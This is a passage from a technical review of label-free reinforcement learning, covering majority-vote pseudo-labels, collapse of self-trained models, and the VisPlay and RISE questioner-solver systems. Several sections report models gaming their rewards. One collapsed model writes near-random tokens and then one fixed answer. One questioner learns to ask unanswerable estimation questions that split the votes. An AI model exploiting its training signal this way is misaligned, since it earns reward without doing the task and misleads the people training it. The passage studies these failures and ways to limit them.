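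Step similarity rose during training, which the researchers took as a sign that the reasoning was becoming more stable. It would also rise if the solver were learning to repeat a template. Checking a sample of steps against the images before and after training would distinguish the two, but they don't report doing this. If the solver did learn a template, it did little visible harm over 2,500 training steps, since even training on step agreement alone left accuracy about the same.

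### CoVo: reasoning that settles on its answer

Before iReasoner, *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used reasoning steps in a different way for text-only models. Its method, CoVo (named after consistency and volatility), measures which answer the model would favor if it had to stop reasoning early, instead of comparing the steps of different rollouts.

Suppose 16 rollouts for a math problem end in three different answers. The program cuts each rollout at the start of every step, adds each of the three answers in turn, and computes how unlikely the model finds that answer:

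d(s, y) = −(1 / |y|) × Σ_k log π(y_k | s, y_1, …, y_(k−1))

Here s is the problem plus the reasoning so far, y is a candidate answer of |y| tokens, and π is the probability the model gives to each token of the answer. A small d means the answer is already likely under the model. Consistency is the share of cut points at which the rollout's own final answer has the smallest d. Volatility is the position of the last cut point at which some other answer had the smallest d, divided by the number of cut points. For example, if another answer has the smallest d at the first three of ten cut points and the rollout's own answer has it at the other seven, consistency is 0.7 and volatility, counting positions from zero, is 0.2.

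On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, consistency averaged 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones. Volatility averaged 0.31 for correct responses and 0.82 for incorrect ones. So when the model was right, it usually favored its final answer from early on.

To turn this into a reward, the program groups rollouts by final answer and represents each rollout as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. It then averages the arrows in each group, and every rollout in the group gets the length of the average arrow as its reward. A minority answer can therefore earn more than the majority answer if the reasoning behind it was steadier, which is impossible under a plain vote. But this part of the method always gives two rollouts with the same answer the same reward, however different their reasoning, so it doesn't solve the problem that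 iReasoner addresses.

Volatility also affects the reward much less than the name suggests. If every rollout in a group becomes more volatile by the same amount, all the arrows turn together and their average keeps its length. Only differences in volatility within a group lower the reward, and by at most about 12 percent, because the angles are always between 0 and 1 radian. The reward is therefore close to the group's average consistency.

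CoVo adds a bonus for steps the model found less predictable, which is meant to keep the rollouts varied. Zhang and colleagues report that reasoning stayed more diverse under CoVo than under GRPO with real labels. iReasoner instead rewards rollouts for resembling each other, which discourages variety.

In its developers' own tests, CoVo did about as well as training on labels and slightly better than majority voting. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 68.2 percent with CoVo, two problems more than the 67.8 percent it scored with majority voting, and 67.4 percent with GRPO on true answers. Wang and colleagues later found CoVo well behind majority voting on all four models they tried. Qwen3-8B-Base, for example, averaged 27.7 percent on eight benchmarks before training, 30.1 with CoVo, 34.5 with majority voting and 40.9 with true answers. Wang and colleagues were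 promoting a competing method, so their comparison isn't neutral either, and they used different models and training questions, but the gaps they found were far larger.

Zhang and colleagues leave VLMs to future work. Images could be difficult for CoVo because a model that misreads a picture may favor the same wrong answer at every step, which would give the rollout perfect consistency and no volatility.

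### Checking whether the steps are true

Training can reward agreement between reasoning steps and steady progress toward an answer without checking whether any claim is true of the image. *SARL* (2026) also rewards reasoning without this check, using a map of how the parts connect to score how well a model organizes its reasoning. On mathematical benchmarks, it matched or beat training on true answers without using any labels. Good organization may well help with a math problem, but a well-organized argument about a photograph can still start from a false claim about what it shows, such as the wrong number of mugs.

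Researchers who want to reward true steps usually train a process reward model, a separate network that scores each step of a response. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) describes one called Perceval, which evaluates the visual claims in a VLM's response and penalizes individual tokens. In the bar-chart example, a model like this could penalize only the misread bar. iReasoner can't do this because it gives each rollout a single number. But Perceval is trained separately, so using it counts as external supervision.

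*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a separate model to score reasoning steps in text, without step annotations or true final answers. In picking the best of eight responses, this scorer was competitive with several trained on human step labels. When it supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, models could still raise their scores without reasoning better, but this happened less often and less severely than with a scorer trained on true labels.

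Scoring steps may not work as well for images. In *Prioritizing the Best*, adding a process reward model to a VLM's training kept mismatches between reasoning and answers from growing much but did not meaningfully reduce them. A reward that ranked the responses to each question against one another reduced the mismatches and also improved answer accuracy.

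## How a wrong majority answer takes over

One update on the photograph of the mug and the sugar bowl makes the wrong count, 2, slightly more probable. The next five rollouts will then tend to include more votes for 2, and the next update will raise its probability again. Over many updates, a slight preference for a wrong answer can become near certainty.

### One question over several updates

The effect is easiest to calculate for an imaginary model that can change the probability of each answer to one question without affecting anything else. Let p_i be the probability of answer i, and R_i the average reward for a rollout that gives it. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, study this case under natural policy gradient, an idealized update that measures the size of a step by how much the model's probabilities change instead of how much its weights change.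 The logarithm of each probability then changes at a rate equal to the answer's reward minus the average reward:

d/dt log p_i = R_i − Σ_k p_k R_k

The average is the same for every answer, so subtracting the equation for answer j from the one for answer i removes it:

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = R_i − R_j

The answer with the higher reward therefore becomes more likely relative to the other. If the reward is the share of other rollouts that give the same answer, the average reward R_i for answer i equals p_i, the probability that the model gives that answer. Suppose the model says 2 mugs with probability 0.6 and 1 mug with probability 0.4. The log-ratio of the first probability to the second then grows at a rate of 0.2 at first, and faster as the gap between them widens.

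Under the majority vote, R_i is the probability that answer i wins, given that one rollout has already produced it. With five rollouts, this is 0.82 for the answer 2 and 0.52 for the answer 1, so the wrong answer gains even faster. Under both rewards, a more probable answer always gets a higher expected reward, whether or not it is correct, so the leading answer keeps moving further ahead of the others. The ordinary policy gradient also multiplies each answer's rate by its probability, which affects how quickly the leading answer takes over but not which answer does.

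The table follows the mug question through five updates with the share reward. Each update is much larger than in real training, to keep the example short.

| Updates | Probability of 2 (wrong) | Probability of 1 (correct) | Chance that 1 wins a vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% | 24% |
| 2 | 71% | 29% | 15% |
| 3 | 79% | 21% | 7% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% | 2% |
| 5 | 93% | 7% | 0.3% |

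The equations describe the average effect, but real training also varies by chance. At the start, the correct count still wins about one vote in three, so a few such wins could shift the model toward it. That chance disappears quickly. After five updates, about 71 percent of groups would consist entirely of 2s, and GRPO makes no update on a unanimous group, so the wrong answer stays in place.

He et al. prove a similar result for majority voting with a KL penalty: the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1. Their proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that each update makes it more probable. These assumptions contain much of the conclusion, but they checked both in experiments. A formula they use also shows that a KL penalty can do little to prevent this convergence. If the vote always picks answer 2, the best trade-off between the reward and a penalty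 of weight β multiplies the original odds of answer 2 over answer 1 by e^(1/β). With the β of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, this factor is about 70 billion.

### More rollouts cannot correct a bias

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each rollout is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of five rollouts are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

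If each rollout is right with probability 0.4, the same calculation gives a 0.32 probability that the majority is right. With 25 rollouts, the two probabilities become about 0.85 and 0.15, and with 101 they become about 0.98 and 0.02. A larger vote more reliably selects the model's most likely answer, so the vote is wrong more often when that answer is wrong.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with fewer than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread across several answers. For example, if a model is right 40 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly among three wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 20 percent, so the correct answer is the most common.

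*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates two sources of error. Bias means that the model's most likely answer is wrong, and sampling noise means that the majority in a particular group of rollouts differs from that most likely answer. With two possible answers and m rollouts, each correct with probability ρ, the chance of a sampling-noise error is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²). This bound shrinks quickly as m grows, but the bias doesn't depend on m. Without outside information, a confident wrong majority can't be distinguished from a confident correct one.

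An experiment in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fits this account. A text-only model averaged 34.4, 34.7 and 34.4 percent over nine benchmarks when trained with 8, 16 and 64 rollouts per question, respectively. Training with 64 rollouts took about three and a half times as long as training with 16.

The number of matching votes gives some indication of whether the majority answer is correct. In *RESTRAIN* (2025), the chance that the most frequent answer was correct fell almost linearly as its vote count dropped. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so voting is least reliable on the hard questions, where a model has the most to learn.

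### Collapse in text-only models

The detailed records of a wrong majority taking over come from text-only models, mostly trained on mathematics problems. Majority voting has also lowered some VLMs' scores, but the figures below don't show how fast or how far a VLM would collapse.

When Ye and colleagues extended majority-vote training, the rollouts came to agree almost completely while accuracy fell to nearly zero. Answers rapidly became less varied as performance fell, until the model gave the same final answer to whole batches of different problems.

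In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. At first, test accuracy rose about as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked between steps 400 and 600, then fell steeply just as the reward and the distance from the starting model jumped. The collapsed model wrote essentially random tokens, followed by nearly the same final answer whatever the question. This earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree.

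In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels*, training on majority-vote pseudo-labels lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro from 39.5 to 10.9 percent. These questions have up to ten options, so the final score is close to random guessing. The same method raised the seven-billion-parameter version's score from 72.4 to 76.1 percent.

Tuning seems to delay the collapse more than prevent it. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for five rewards derived from the model's own outputs. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. When they combined the settings that helped, a small model trained on DAPO still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The starting model also mattered. A Llama base model failed within 40 steps, while a small Qwen model that had already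 learned from worked reasoning examples kept most of its rewards accurate throughout.

An average score can hide much of the damage. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems while three models trained on them by majority vote. The model could already solve about 44.5 percent of the problems, and it solved these more consistently after training. It got worse on 21.6 percent and learned to solve only 0.7 percent from scratch.

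Lin and colleagues also tracked how often the majority answer to a problem changed from one step to the next. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1 percent of samples while the majority answer was still changing often, and in 3.3 percent after the majority answer settled. Problems that got worse rarely recovered. Similarly, in the mug table, the correct answer has a real chance only in the first few updates.

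They count 53.8 percent of the MATH-500 problems as degraded for this model, yet report that its accuracy rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent. If the model had ended up wrong on all the degraded problems, its accuracy couldn't have exceeded 46.2 percent. Either the degraded category includes partial losses, or the count and the final accuracy come from different points in training.

### Masking the wrong pseudo-labels

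Agreement rises as accuracy falls in several of these runs, but that alone doesn't prove that wrong pseudo-labels cause the collapse, because long training on one kind of problem might damage a model anyway. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training each of three Qwen3 models with true answers, with majority-vote answers, and with majority-vote answers after removing every question whose vote was wrong.

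Training with ordinary majority voting briefly improved the models, then made them much worse. When the wrong pseudo-labels were masked, performance stayed stable. The share of correct pseudo-labels fell steadily before performance dropped sharply, which is consistent with wrong votes producing more wrong votes.

The masked run is the most direct evidence that wrong pseudo-labels drive the collapse, but it also trains on fewer and easier questions, because wrong votes are more common on hard ones. Shafayat and colleagues found that easier questions alone help. They trained on the third of DAPO where the starting model's votes agreed most, a selection that requires no true answers, and saw no collapse over three passes. Masking an equal number of similarly hard questions with correct votes would show whether the effect comes from removing wrong labels or from training on fewer, easier questions.

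Masking can't fix the problem in training without labels, because it requires knowing which votes are wrong. It does help diagnose the problem, and it motivated the same team's method of obtaining true labels for a few questions.

### Why the number of questions matters

The calculation for a single question predicts that, for each question, the model will converge on the answer it initially gave most often. It does not explain why the model would come to give the same answer to thousands of unrelated problems.

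He and colleagues found that this failure depends on how many problems the model trains on. They drew sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each set for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs at 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds and got the same pattern.

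Repetition can't be the cause, because training used each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only once or twice in the largest. The model trained on 32 problems also stayed closer to its starting point, with KL divergence reaching 0.057, about half the value with 512 problems.

Training on small sets of problems stayed stable even when the majority answers were wrong. He et al. chose 32 problems on which the starting model had a clear but wrong majority answer. After 100 training steps, none of the majority answers were correct, yet the model's scores improved on two separate sets of competition problems. So a model can become certain of wrong answers to a few questions without getting worse overall.

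Shafayat and colleagues suggest that when a model trains on few questions, its rollouts soon agree on each one and the updates stop. With a large set, the model keeps encountering questions on which its rollouts disagree, so training continues to reward agreement, and the model can easily earn that reward by giving the same answer to every question.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns a related idea into a mathematical model. Imagine N questions, each with two possible answers, A and B. The model's preference on question i is

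z_i = u_i + λv

A positive z_i favors A and a negative one favors B. The number u_i affects only question i, while v affects all the questions, and λ sets the strength of v's effect. In a real network, v could represent a general tendency to answer with a small number or a particular letter.

Each vote pushes z_i further from zero, toward whichever answer already leads. If half the questions lean toward A and half toward B, their pushes on v cancel. But the votes are random, so v will sometimes drift a little, say toward A. Questions leaning toward A then become more certain, and those leaning toward B become less certain. The pushes no longer cancel, and v moves further toward A. With three rollouts per question, this imbalance grows while the probability of A on each question is between about 21 and 79 percent.

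The outcome depends on which process finishes first. Training works on each u_i only when question i comes up, so individual questions settle more slowly as N increases. Every question moves v, so v doesn't slow down. Above a critical number of questions, the shared preference wins and they all end up with the same answer:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² G)

Here δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, and G decreases as the model's initial confidence increases. Doubling λ therefore cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter.

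In simulations with λ = 0.1 and 62 percent initial confidence on every question, the critical number was about 536. Above this number, accuracy fell to chance, even though the initial majority was correct on 80 percent of the questions. The similarity to the 512 problems in He and colleagues' experiment means little because Ding chose the value of λ.

A test on a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use, supports the mechanism. The task was to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. When Ding built the network so that no parameter could push every answer the same way, it never collapsed, and restoring such a parameter brought the collapse back. However, predictions made from the network before training correctly placed the risk of collapse above or below 50 percent in only 71 percent of cases, and they usually underestimated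 the risk. Nobody has yet shown that the same mechanism explains collapse in a full-size language model.

The critical number will also differ between models. Majority voting hurt Singh and colleagues' VLM with only 20 training questions per dataset but helped Wei and colleagues' VLM with thousands, so a small training set does not guarantee that majority voting will help.

Combining updates from many questions can also reduce the effect of wrong votes. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compared the updates from majority votes with those from true answers, using the same rollouts. For a single question, the two updates often pointed in quite different directions. Summed over many questions, they pointed in the same direction, within measurement error, on all five text-only models. The errors from wrong votes were largely unrelated, so they mostly canceled out.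 In the first training batch of one model, the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of the questions whose own vote was wrong.

On this account, the effect of errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. Wilson and colleagues could randomly flip up to 30 percent of the true rewards without changing the direction of the update. When they flipped the same share by a fixed rule, targeting the longest correct and the shortest incorrect responses, the update no longer went in the right direction. This helps explain why training can go well at first despite many wrong votes, and why it fails once the wrong votes all favor the same answer.

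The comparison omits questions on which the rollouts were all right or all wrong (92 of 256 for the main model), because rewards based on the true answers produce no update there. The omitted questions include some of the most harmful cases, since majority voting still rewards a wrong answer when the rollouts are all wrong but disagree with each other. VLMs may also make more errors that share a cause, such as counting lookalike objects or answering from the wording alone, which could skew answers to many questions in the same way. Wilson and colleagues did not test any images.

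### Changing the update

Several methods keep the vote but change how the model learns from it. The methods described here were all tested on text-only models, so it isn't known how well they would work on VLMs.

GRPO normally applies a rollout's advantage to every token. Ye and colleagues propose OM-GRPO (outcome-masked GRPO), which trains on every token except those in the final answer. They had noticed that under majority voting, the answer tokens moved away from the original model much faster than the reasoning tokens did. With the answer masked, training can't directly make the same answer more probable on every question.

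OM-GRPO stayed stable for ten passes through 7,500 mathematics problems, while majority voting collapsed. Its average scores on three models were 0.3 to 0.7 points lower than those from training with true answers. The full method also has the model compare pairs of its own solutions to get more votes. Removing only the mask, while keeping these comparisons, lowered the averages by 0.5 to 1.1 points and brought back the collapse. With a partial mask, training was stable when answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, got gradually worse at half, and collapsed quickly at three quarters.

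The mask blocks the shortcut of repeating one answer everywhere, but it doesn't correct a wrong majority vote. If three rollouts describe two mugs, their descriptions still get a positive advantage and become more probable, and they will usually lead to the answer 2.

*SpeCal* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), short for spectral calibration, uses the network's internal activations to weight rollouts. It averages the activations over each rollout to get a vector, then examines how the vectors in a group differ. A group gets more weight if its vectors vary substantially and do so along a moderate number of independent directions. Within a group, a rollout gets more weight if its vector differs from the average of the others mainly in directions along which the others also vary.

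On two text-only eight-billion-parameter models, SpeCal beat the strongest label-free methods by an average of 2.7 points on mathematics and 1.1 points on general reasoning. It can reduce the influence of a group that looks unreliable. But its weights rescale the advantages without changing their signs, so a rollout that matches a wrong majority still becomes more likely. If most rollouts misread the image in the same way, their activations might even look well supported.

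*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* proposes addressing sampling noise with a method based on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The preferred response is one that matches the majority vote. When the vote is weak, the method gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks in the intended order. These pairs produce smaller updates, so an uncertain vote changes the model less.

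The paper reports that this method matched or beat the best competing one in 24 of 30 comparisons. In two of those 24, every method collapsed, including this one. The method protects least against a confident wrong majority, because it applies the least caution when the vote is strong.

Lin and colleagues instead try to preserve minority answers while the majority is still changing. Their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces the reward for unstable votes, gives a small reward to common minority answers, and sometimes skips questions whose answers have settled after a period of disagreement. For Llama-3.2-3B, it cut the share of degraded problems from 60.2 to 28.0 percent. In the mug example, the correct count would receive a small reward as long as it remained a common minority answer. However, the method doesn't distinguish correct minority answers from wrong ones, so it would reward a common mistake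 in the same way.

A bonus for rare answers also delays commitment, though it changes the reward as well as the update. Hwang and Hwang calculate that when one answer leads and the others are equally likely, preventing collapse with G rollouts requires a bonus coefficient above 1/log(G − 1), or about 0.37 for 16 rollouts. Adding the bonus after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation requires a coefficient two to three times larger. In their test on MATH-500, a bonus added before the division prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples, but the accuracy of single answers was lower than with plain majority voting. They also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike cannot change their order, so it can keep the correct count of mugs from disappearing but can't make it the most likely answer.

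Simpler precautions limit how long the model learns from its own changing votes. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote once on every question, then trained on those fixed labels. Training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy. Labels that were wrong at the start stayed wrong, but the model could no longer add new errors to them as it changed.

Early stopping keeps a version of the model from before the collapse. In the DAPO run, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so Shafayat and colleagues could find a good stopping point by holding out just 1 percent of the problems, about 170, with their true answers. This still requires some external supervision, even though the labels never enter the reward. A sudden jump in agreement or in KL divergence could signal a collapse without labels, but in that run accuracy was already falling when either appeared.

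## How question writing goes wrong, and a supervisor that limits it

Voting reinforces whichever answer the solver already gives most often, so its effect depends heavily on which questions the solver trains on. In EvoLMM and VisPlay, the questioner writes those questions, and its reward depends on how much the solver's answers disagree.

Some disagreement is useful because, under GRPO, a question on which all rollouts agree produces no update. The rewards from a vote vary most when about half the rollouts match the majority. With an answer key, the equivalent would be a question that the solver gets right about half the time, which is a sensible level of difficulty. Without a key, the reward is the same whether answers disagree because the question is hard, because it is vague, or because the image doesn't contain the answer.

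### Rewards for disagreement

Thawakar and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all rollouts agree and increases as the answers spread out:

H = −Σ_a p_a ln p_a

Here p_a is the share of rollouts that gave answer a. EvoLMM's questioner then gets a bell-shaped reward that peaks at an entropy of 0.90:

r = exp(−(H − 0.90)² / (2 × 0.35²))

VisPlay's reward is 1 − |2c − 1|, where c is the share of rollouts that give the majority answer. RISE uses min(c, 1 − c), which is half of VisPlay's reward. Both peak when c is 1/2.

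The table shows what each formula gives for a question with five rollouts, before any other terms in the reward.

| Votes for each answer | Majority share | EvoLMM | VisPlay | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3, 2 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
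| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

EvoLMM's questioner receives a reward of 0.81 for the question about the mugs, which got three votes for 2 and two for 1. This reward trains the questioner to ask more questions like it, and because the majority answer is wrong, the solver learns to miscount.

The reward itself creates this conflict. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each rollout is right with probability 0.9. A majority of five is then right 99 percent of the time, but because most groups are unanimous, EvoLMM's questioner receives an average reward of only about 0.26. If each rollout is right with probability 0.5, the average reward rises to about 0.67, but the majority is right only half the time. With more than two possible answers, the majority can be right more often than that, but the general pattern remains, since *RESTRAIN* found that a majority answer with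 fewer votes is less likely to be correct.

EvoLMM's reward also peaks at a higher entropy than two different answers can produce. Two answers have an entropy of at most 0.69, when they are evenly split, so the highest rewards go to questions that get at least three different answers.

Two examples from EvoLMM's training show that its reward barely distinguishes good questions from bad ones. "Count the shapes," a vague question from early in training, gets 0.47, with only two of five answers matching. A much better question from late in training asks which labeled vertex of a figure can be reached without crossing a diagonal. It gets 0.52, with four of five answers matching. VisPlay's formula would give the vague question twice the reward of the better one.

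Thawakar and colleagues report that the questions moved toward moderate difficulty during training. However, they measure difficulty by how much the solver's answers disagree, so the shift mostly confirms that the questioner learned to earn its reward. The failures they list include vague questions, such as "Which trend is overall the most stable?", and repeated question templates on chart-heavy data.

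### VisPlay's two roles

VisPlay, by He and colleagues, trains two copies of one VLM in turn with GRPO, one as the questioner and the other as the solver, which the paper calls the reasoner.

In the first half of a round, the solver stays fixed. The questioner writes eight questions about an image, and the solver answers each one several times. For each question, the questioner gets the disagreement reward minus a penalty for repetition. A program groups questions with similar wording using BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences, and the penalty increases with the size of the group. A question gets zero if its total is negative or it isn't in the required format.

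In the second half, the questioner stays fixed and writes a new pool of questions. The solver votes on each, and the program keeps a question only if the majority answer's share of the votes is between 0.25 and 0.75. The solver then trains on the majority answers as pseudo-labels, which stay fixed until the next round.

The upper limit removes questions that would teach the solver little, but those questions also tend to have the most reliable labels. The question about the mugs has a share of 0.6, so it stays in.

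VisPlay's disagreement reward and filter closely follow *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a text-only system for mathematics. *R-Zero* argues that the filter also acts as quality control, because a very low majority share often means the question is ambiguous or its label is unreliable. Removing the filter lowered one model's score on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7 percent. But a question with two reasonable interpretations may well split the votes evenly, and the filter would then keep it.

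Removing the repetition penalty also hurt performance in R-Zero, where the same model's average on mathematics fell from 49.1 to 45.8. R-Zero compares all the questions in a training batch, whereas VisPlay compares only questions about the same image. VisPlay's questioner can therefore ask for a count of something in every image without penalty. It can also avoid the penalty by rewording a question, since "How many mugs are there?" and "What is the number of cups?" share few word sequences.

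### VisPlay's results

He and colleagues trained three models on the images from Vision-47K, a collection of about 47,000 pictures, including charts, medical scans, exam and textbook figures, and driving scenes. According to their supplement, each role got 20 updates per round for the 3-billion-parameter model and 10 for the larger ones.

Only two of the 15 averages printed in the paper's main table match the mean of the seven benchmark scores beside them, so the averages below, in percent, are recalculated from those scores. The third column is for a solver trained on questions from an untrained questioner.

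| Model | Before training | Untrained questioner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.2 | 39.4 | 45.6 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.4 | 46.1 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 49.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 52.4 | 45.8 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 51.3 |

The paper reports that MiMo-VL-7B's average rose from 43.6 to 45.7, but when recalculated, it fell by about a point. The correction also weakens the case for training the questioner. With an untrained questioner, the paper lists the Qwen2.5-VL-7B solver's average as 38.3, below its starting score. The recalculated average is 46.1, higher than in either of VisPlay's first two rounds.

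Much of the gain on the Qwen models may come from learning to answer in the expected format. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 23.1 percent on MMMU in tests by He and colleagues, but 51.1 percent in tests by Thawakar and colleagues. After three rounds of VisPlay it reached 38.3 percent, still well below the higher untrained score. Similarly, the smaller Qwen model rose from 32.8 to 90.5 percent on HallusionBench, a yes/no test of visual errors, but its starting score was below the roughly 50 percent that guessing should produce.

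Xu and colleagues, who developed RISE, also tested VisPlay on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 49.7 percent on MMMU before training. VisPlay raised that score by 3.4 points, compared with 15.2 in the original paper, and lowered the MATH-Vision score by 0.4 points, compared with a gain of 7.1 in the original. Xu and colleagues had a competing method to promote, but their starting score is close to the one reported in EvoLMM, so their lower results seem more credible.

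### The falling accuracy of the labels

VisPlay's pseudo-labels became less accurate as its questions changed. Using questions that the questioner from each round wrote about the same 200 images, the VisPlay paper estimated that 72 percent of the labels were correct in the first round, 65 percent in the second and 61 percent in the third.

These estimates come from another model, ChatGLM-Flash, and the paper doesn't report how often that model was right. If there was one question per image, each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points. An 11-point drop is larger than chance would usually produce, but the exact levels are uncertain.

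R-Zero, a text-only method, shows a similar decline. Its label accuracy fell from 79 to 69 to 63 percent over three rounds, measured against GPT-4o's answers on 200 sampled questions per round. Human checks have found error rates in the same range. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, reports that 24 percent of majority-vote labels were wrong.

Labels this poor can still help training, because they only need to be more accurate than the solver's usual answers. VisPlay's starting model answered 39 percent of the first-round questions correctly, and the labels were 33 points more accurate. By the third round, the solver that produced the labels was answering 41.5 percent correctly and the labels were less than 20 points better, so voting was helping less as training went on.

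R-Zero's scores also fell after early gains. A model with four billion parameters rose from 42.6 to 49.1 percent on mathematics over three rounds, then dropped to 46.5 in the fourth. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked in the first round. The decline came later in larger models, but it happened in all of them. Less accurate labels are a plausible cause, though these runs don't isolate their effect.

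The VisPlay paper attributes the method's falling label accuracy to harder questions. The starting model's score on each new set of questions did fall, but only from 39 to 36 percent, and a lower score could also mean that the questions were getting worse. Some of the questions the paper presents as evidence of progress are doubtful. One from the second round says to give the right side of a lung X-ray a score of 1 and the left a score of 0, then asks for the difference, which anyone can work out without the image. A third-round question asks which rib has a line about 2.5 centimeters above the midpoint of the image, which can't be determined unless the X-ray includes a scale.

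According to its paper, VisPlay has no definitive way to verify the data it generates. The paper lists error accumulation as a problem for future work.

### Questions the image cannot answer

Xu and colleagues found that when nothing checks its questions, a questioner increasingly asks for estimates of quantities or physical values that can't be determined from one picture. The solver has to guess, so its answers vary, which brings the majority share close to the rewarded level. Asking for estimates is therefore an easier way to earn the reward than writing a difficult question that has an answer.

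The questioner's instructions may contribute to this. Both VisPlay and RISE allow multiple-choice, numerical, and "regression" questions; regression questions ask for a continuous value. VisPlay gives measurements and coordinates as examples. RISE asks for questions with a unique, verifiable answer, but that instruction alone didn't stop the drift.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of generated questions that were valid and correctly labeled fell below 10 percent late in training. The questions also became less varied, as counting and estimation replaced other types. In the version that switched rapidly between the two roles, the average score over seven benchmarks was 50.43 percent after 20 updates and 50.42 after 40, but fell to 44.85 after 60, below the untrained model's 48.17. The MMMU score alone dropped by 11 points.

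### How RISE limits the damage

RISE adds a supervisor, a way of balancing question types and a faster training schedule. The supervisor is the current solver with different instructions. It first judges whether each question is well formed, relates to the image, can be answered from the image alone and matches the skill that the questioner declared for it. The questioner's reward is then

r = min(c, 1 − c) + 0.2v + 0.2b

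where v is 1 if the supervisor accepts the question and 0 if it doesn't, and b is a bonus for rare skills. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

The validity term alone can't prevent unanswerable questions from receiving high rewards. An unanswerable question that splits the votes evenly receives 0.5 even if the supervisor rejects it, while an accepted question on which eight of ten rollouts agree receives only 0.4 before any bonus. After the vote, the supervisor also judges whether the majority answer is correct. The solver trains only on questions that pass both this check and the validity check and have a majority share between 0.3 and 0.8. Xu and colleagues always switched the supervisor's roles in reward and filtering on or off together, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from each.

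To keep the questions varied, RISE divides them into six skills: coarse perception, fine-grained perception, instance reasoning, logical reasoning, math and counting, and science and technology. The bonus is

b = max((n̄ − n_k) / n̄, 0)

where n_k is the number of recent questions for skill k and n̄ is the average across the six skills. If the average is 20, a skill with five questions gets a bonus of 0.75, which adds 0.15 to the reward. A skill with 60 questions gets nothing. The solver's training data also includes roughly equal numbers from each skill.

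A questioner could collect the bonus by labeling a counting question as logical reasoning. To prevent this, the supervisor's instructions rule out questions that depend mainly on counting or estimation for every skill except math and counting.

Under the new schedule, each role trains for five updates at a time instead of 20, so the questioner doesn't spend a long phase adapting to an outdated solver. The table shows the benchmark averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percent.

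| Version | 20 updates | 40 updates | 60 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow switching, no supervisor | 49.58 | 50.32 | 49.96 |
| Fast switching, no supervisor | 50.43 | 50.42 | 44.85 |
| Slow switching, supervisor | 49.81 | 50.80 | 50.80 |
| Fast switching, supervisor | 50.64 | 51.65 | 51.71 |
| Full RISE, with skill balancing | 51.20 | 51.74 | 52.26 |

The full system finished 4.1 points above the untrained model. The supervisor made a difference of nearly seven points with fast switching but less than one with slow switching. So, at least within 60 updates, much of what the supervisor prevents on this model is a collapse caused by RISE's own faster schedule. A questioner that gets feedback from the current solver more often can presumably also find ways to exploit the reward sooner.

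Switching after every update gave the best early score of the schedules tested with the supervisor, 50.94 after 20 updates, but the score did not improve after that. Xu and colleagues suggest that the questioner was adapting to temporary weaknesses in the solver, and that the solver had too little time to learn from each set of questions.

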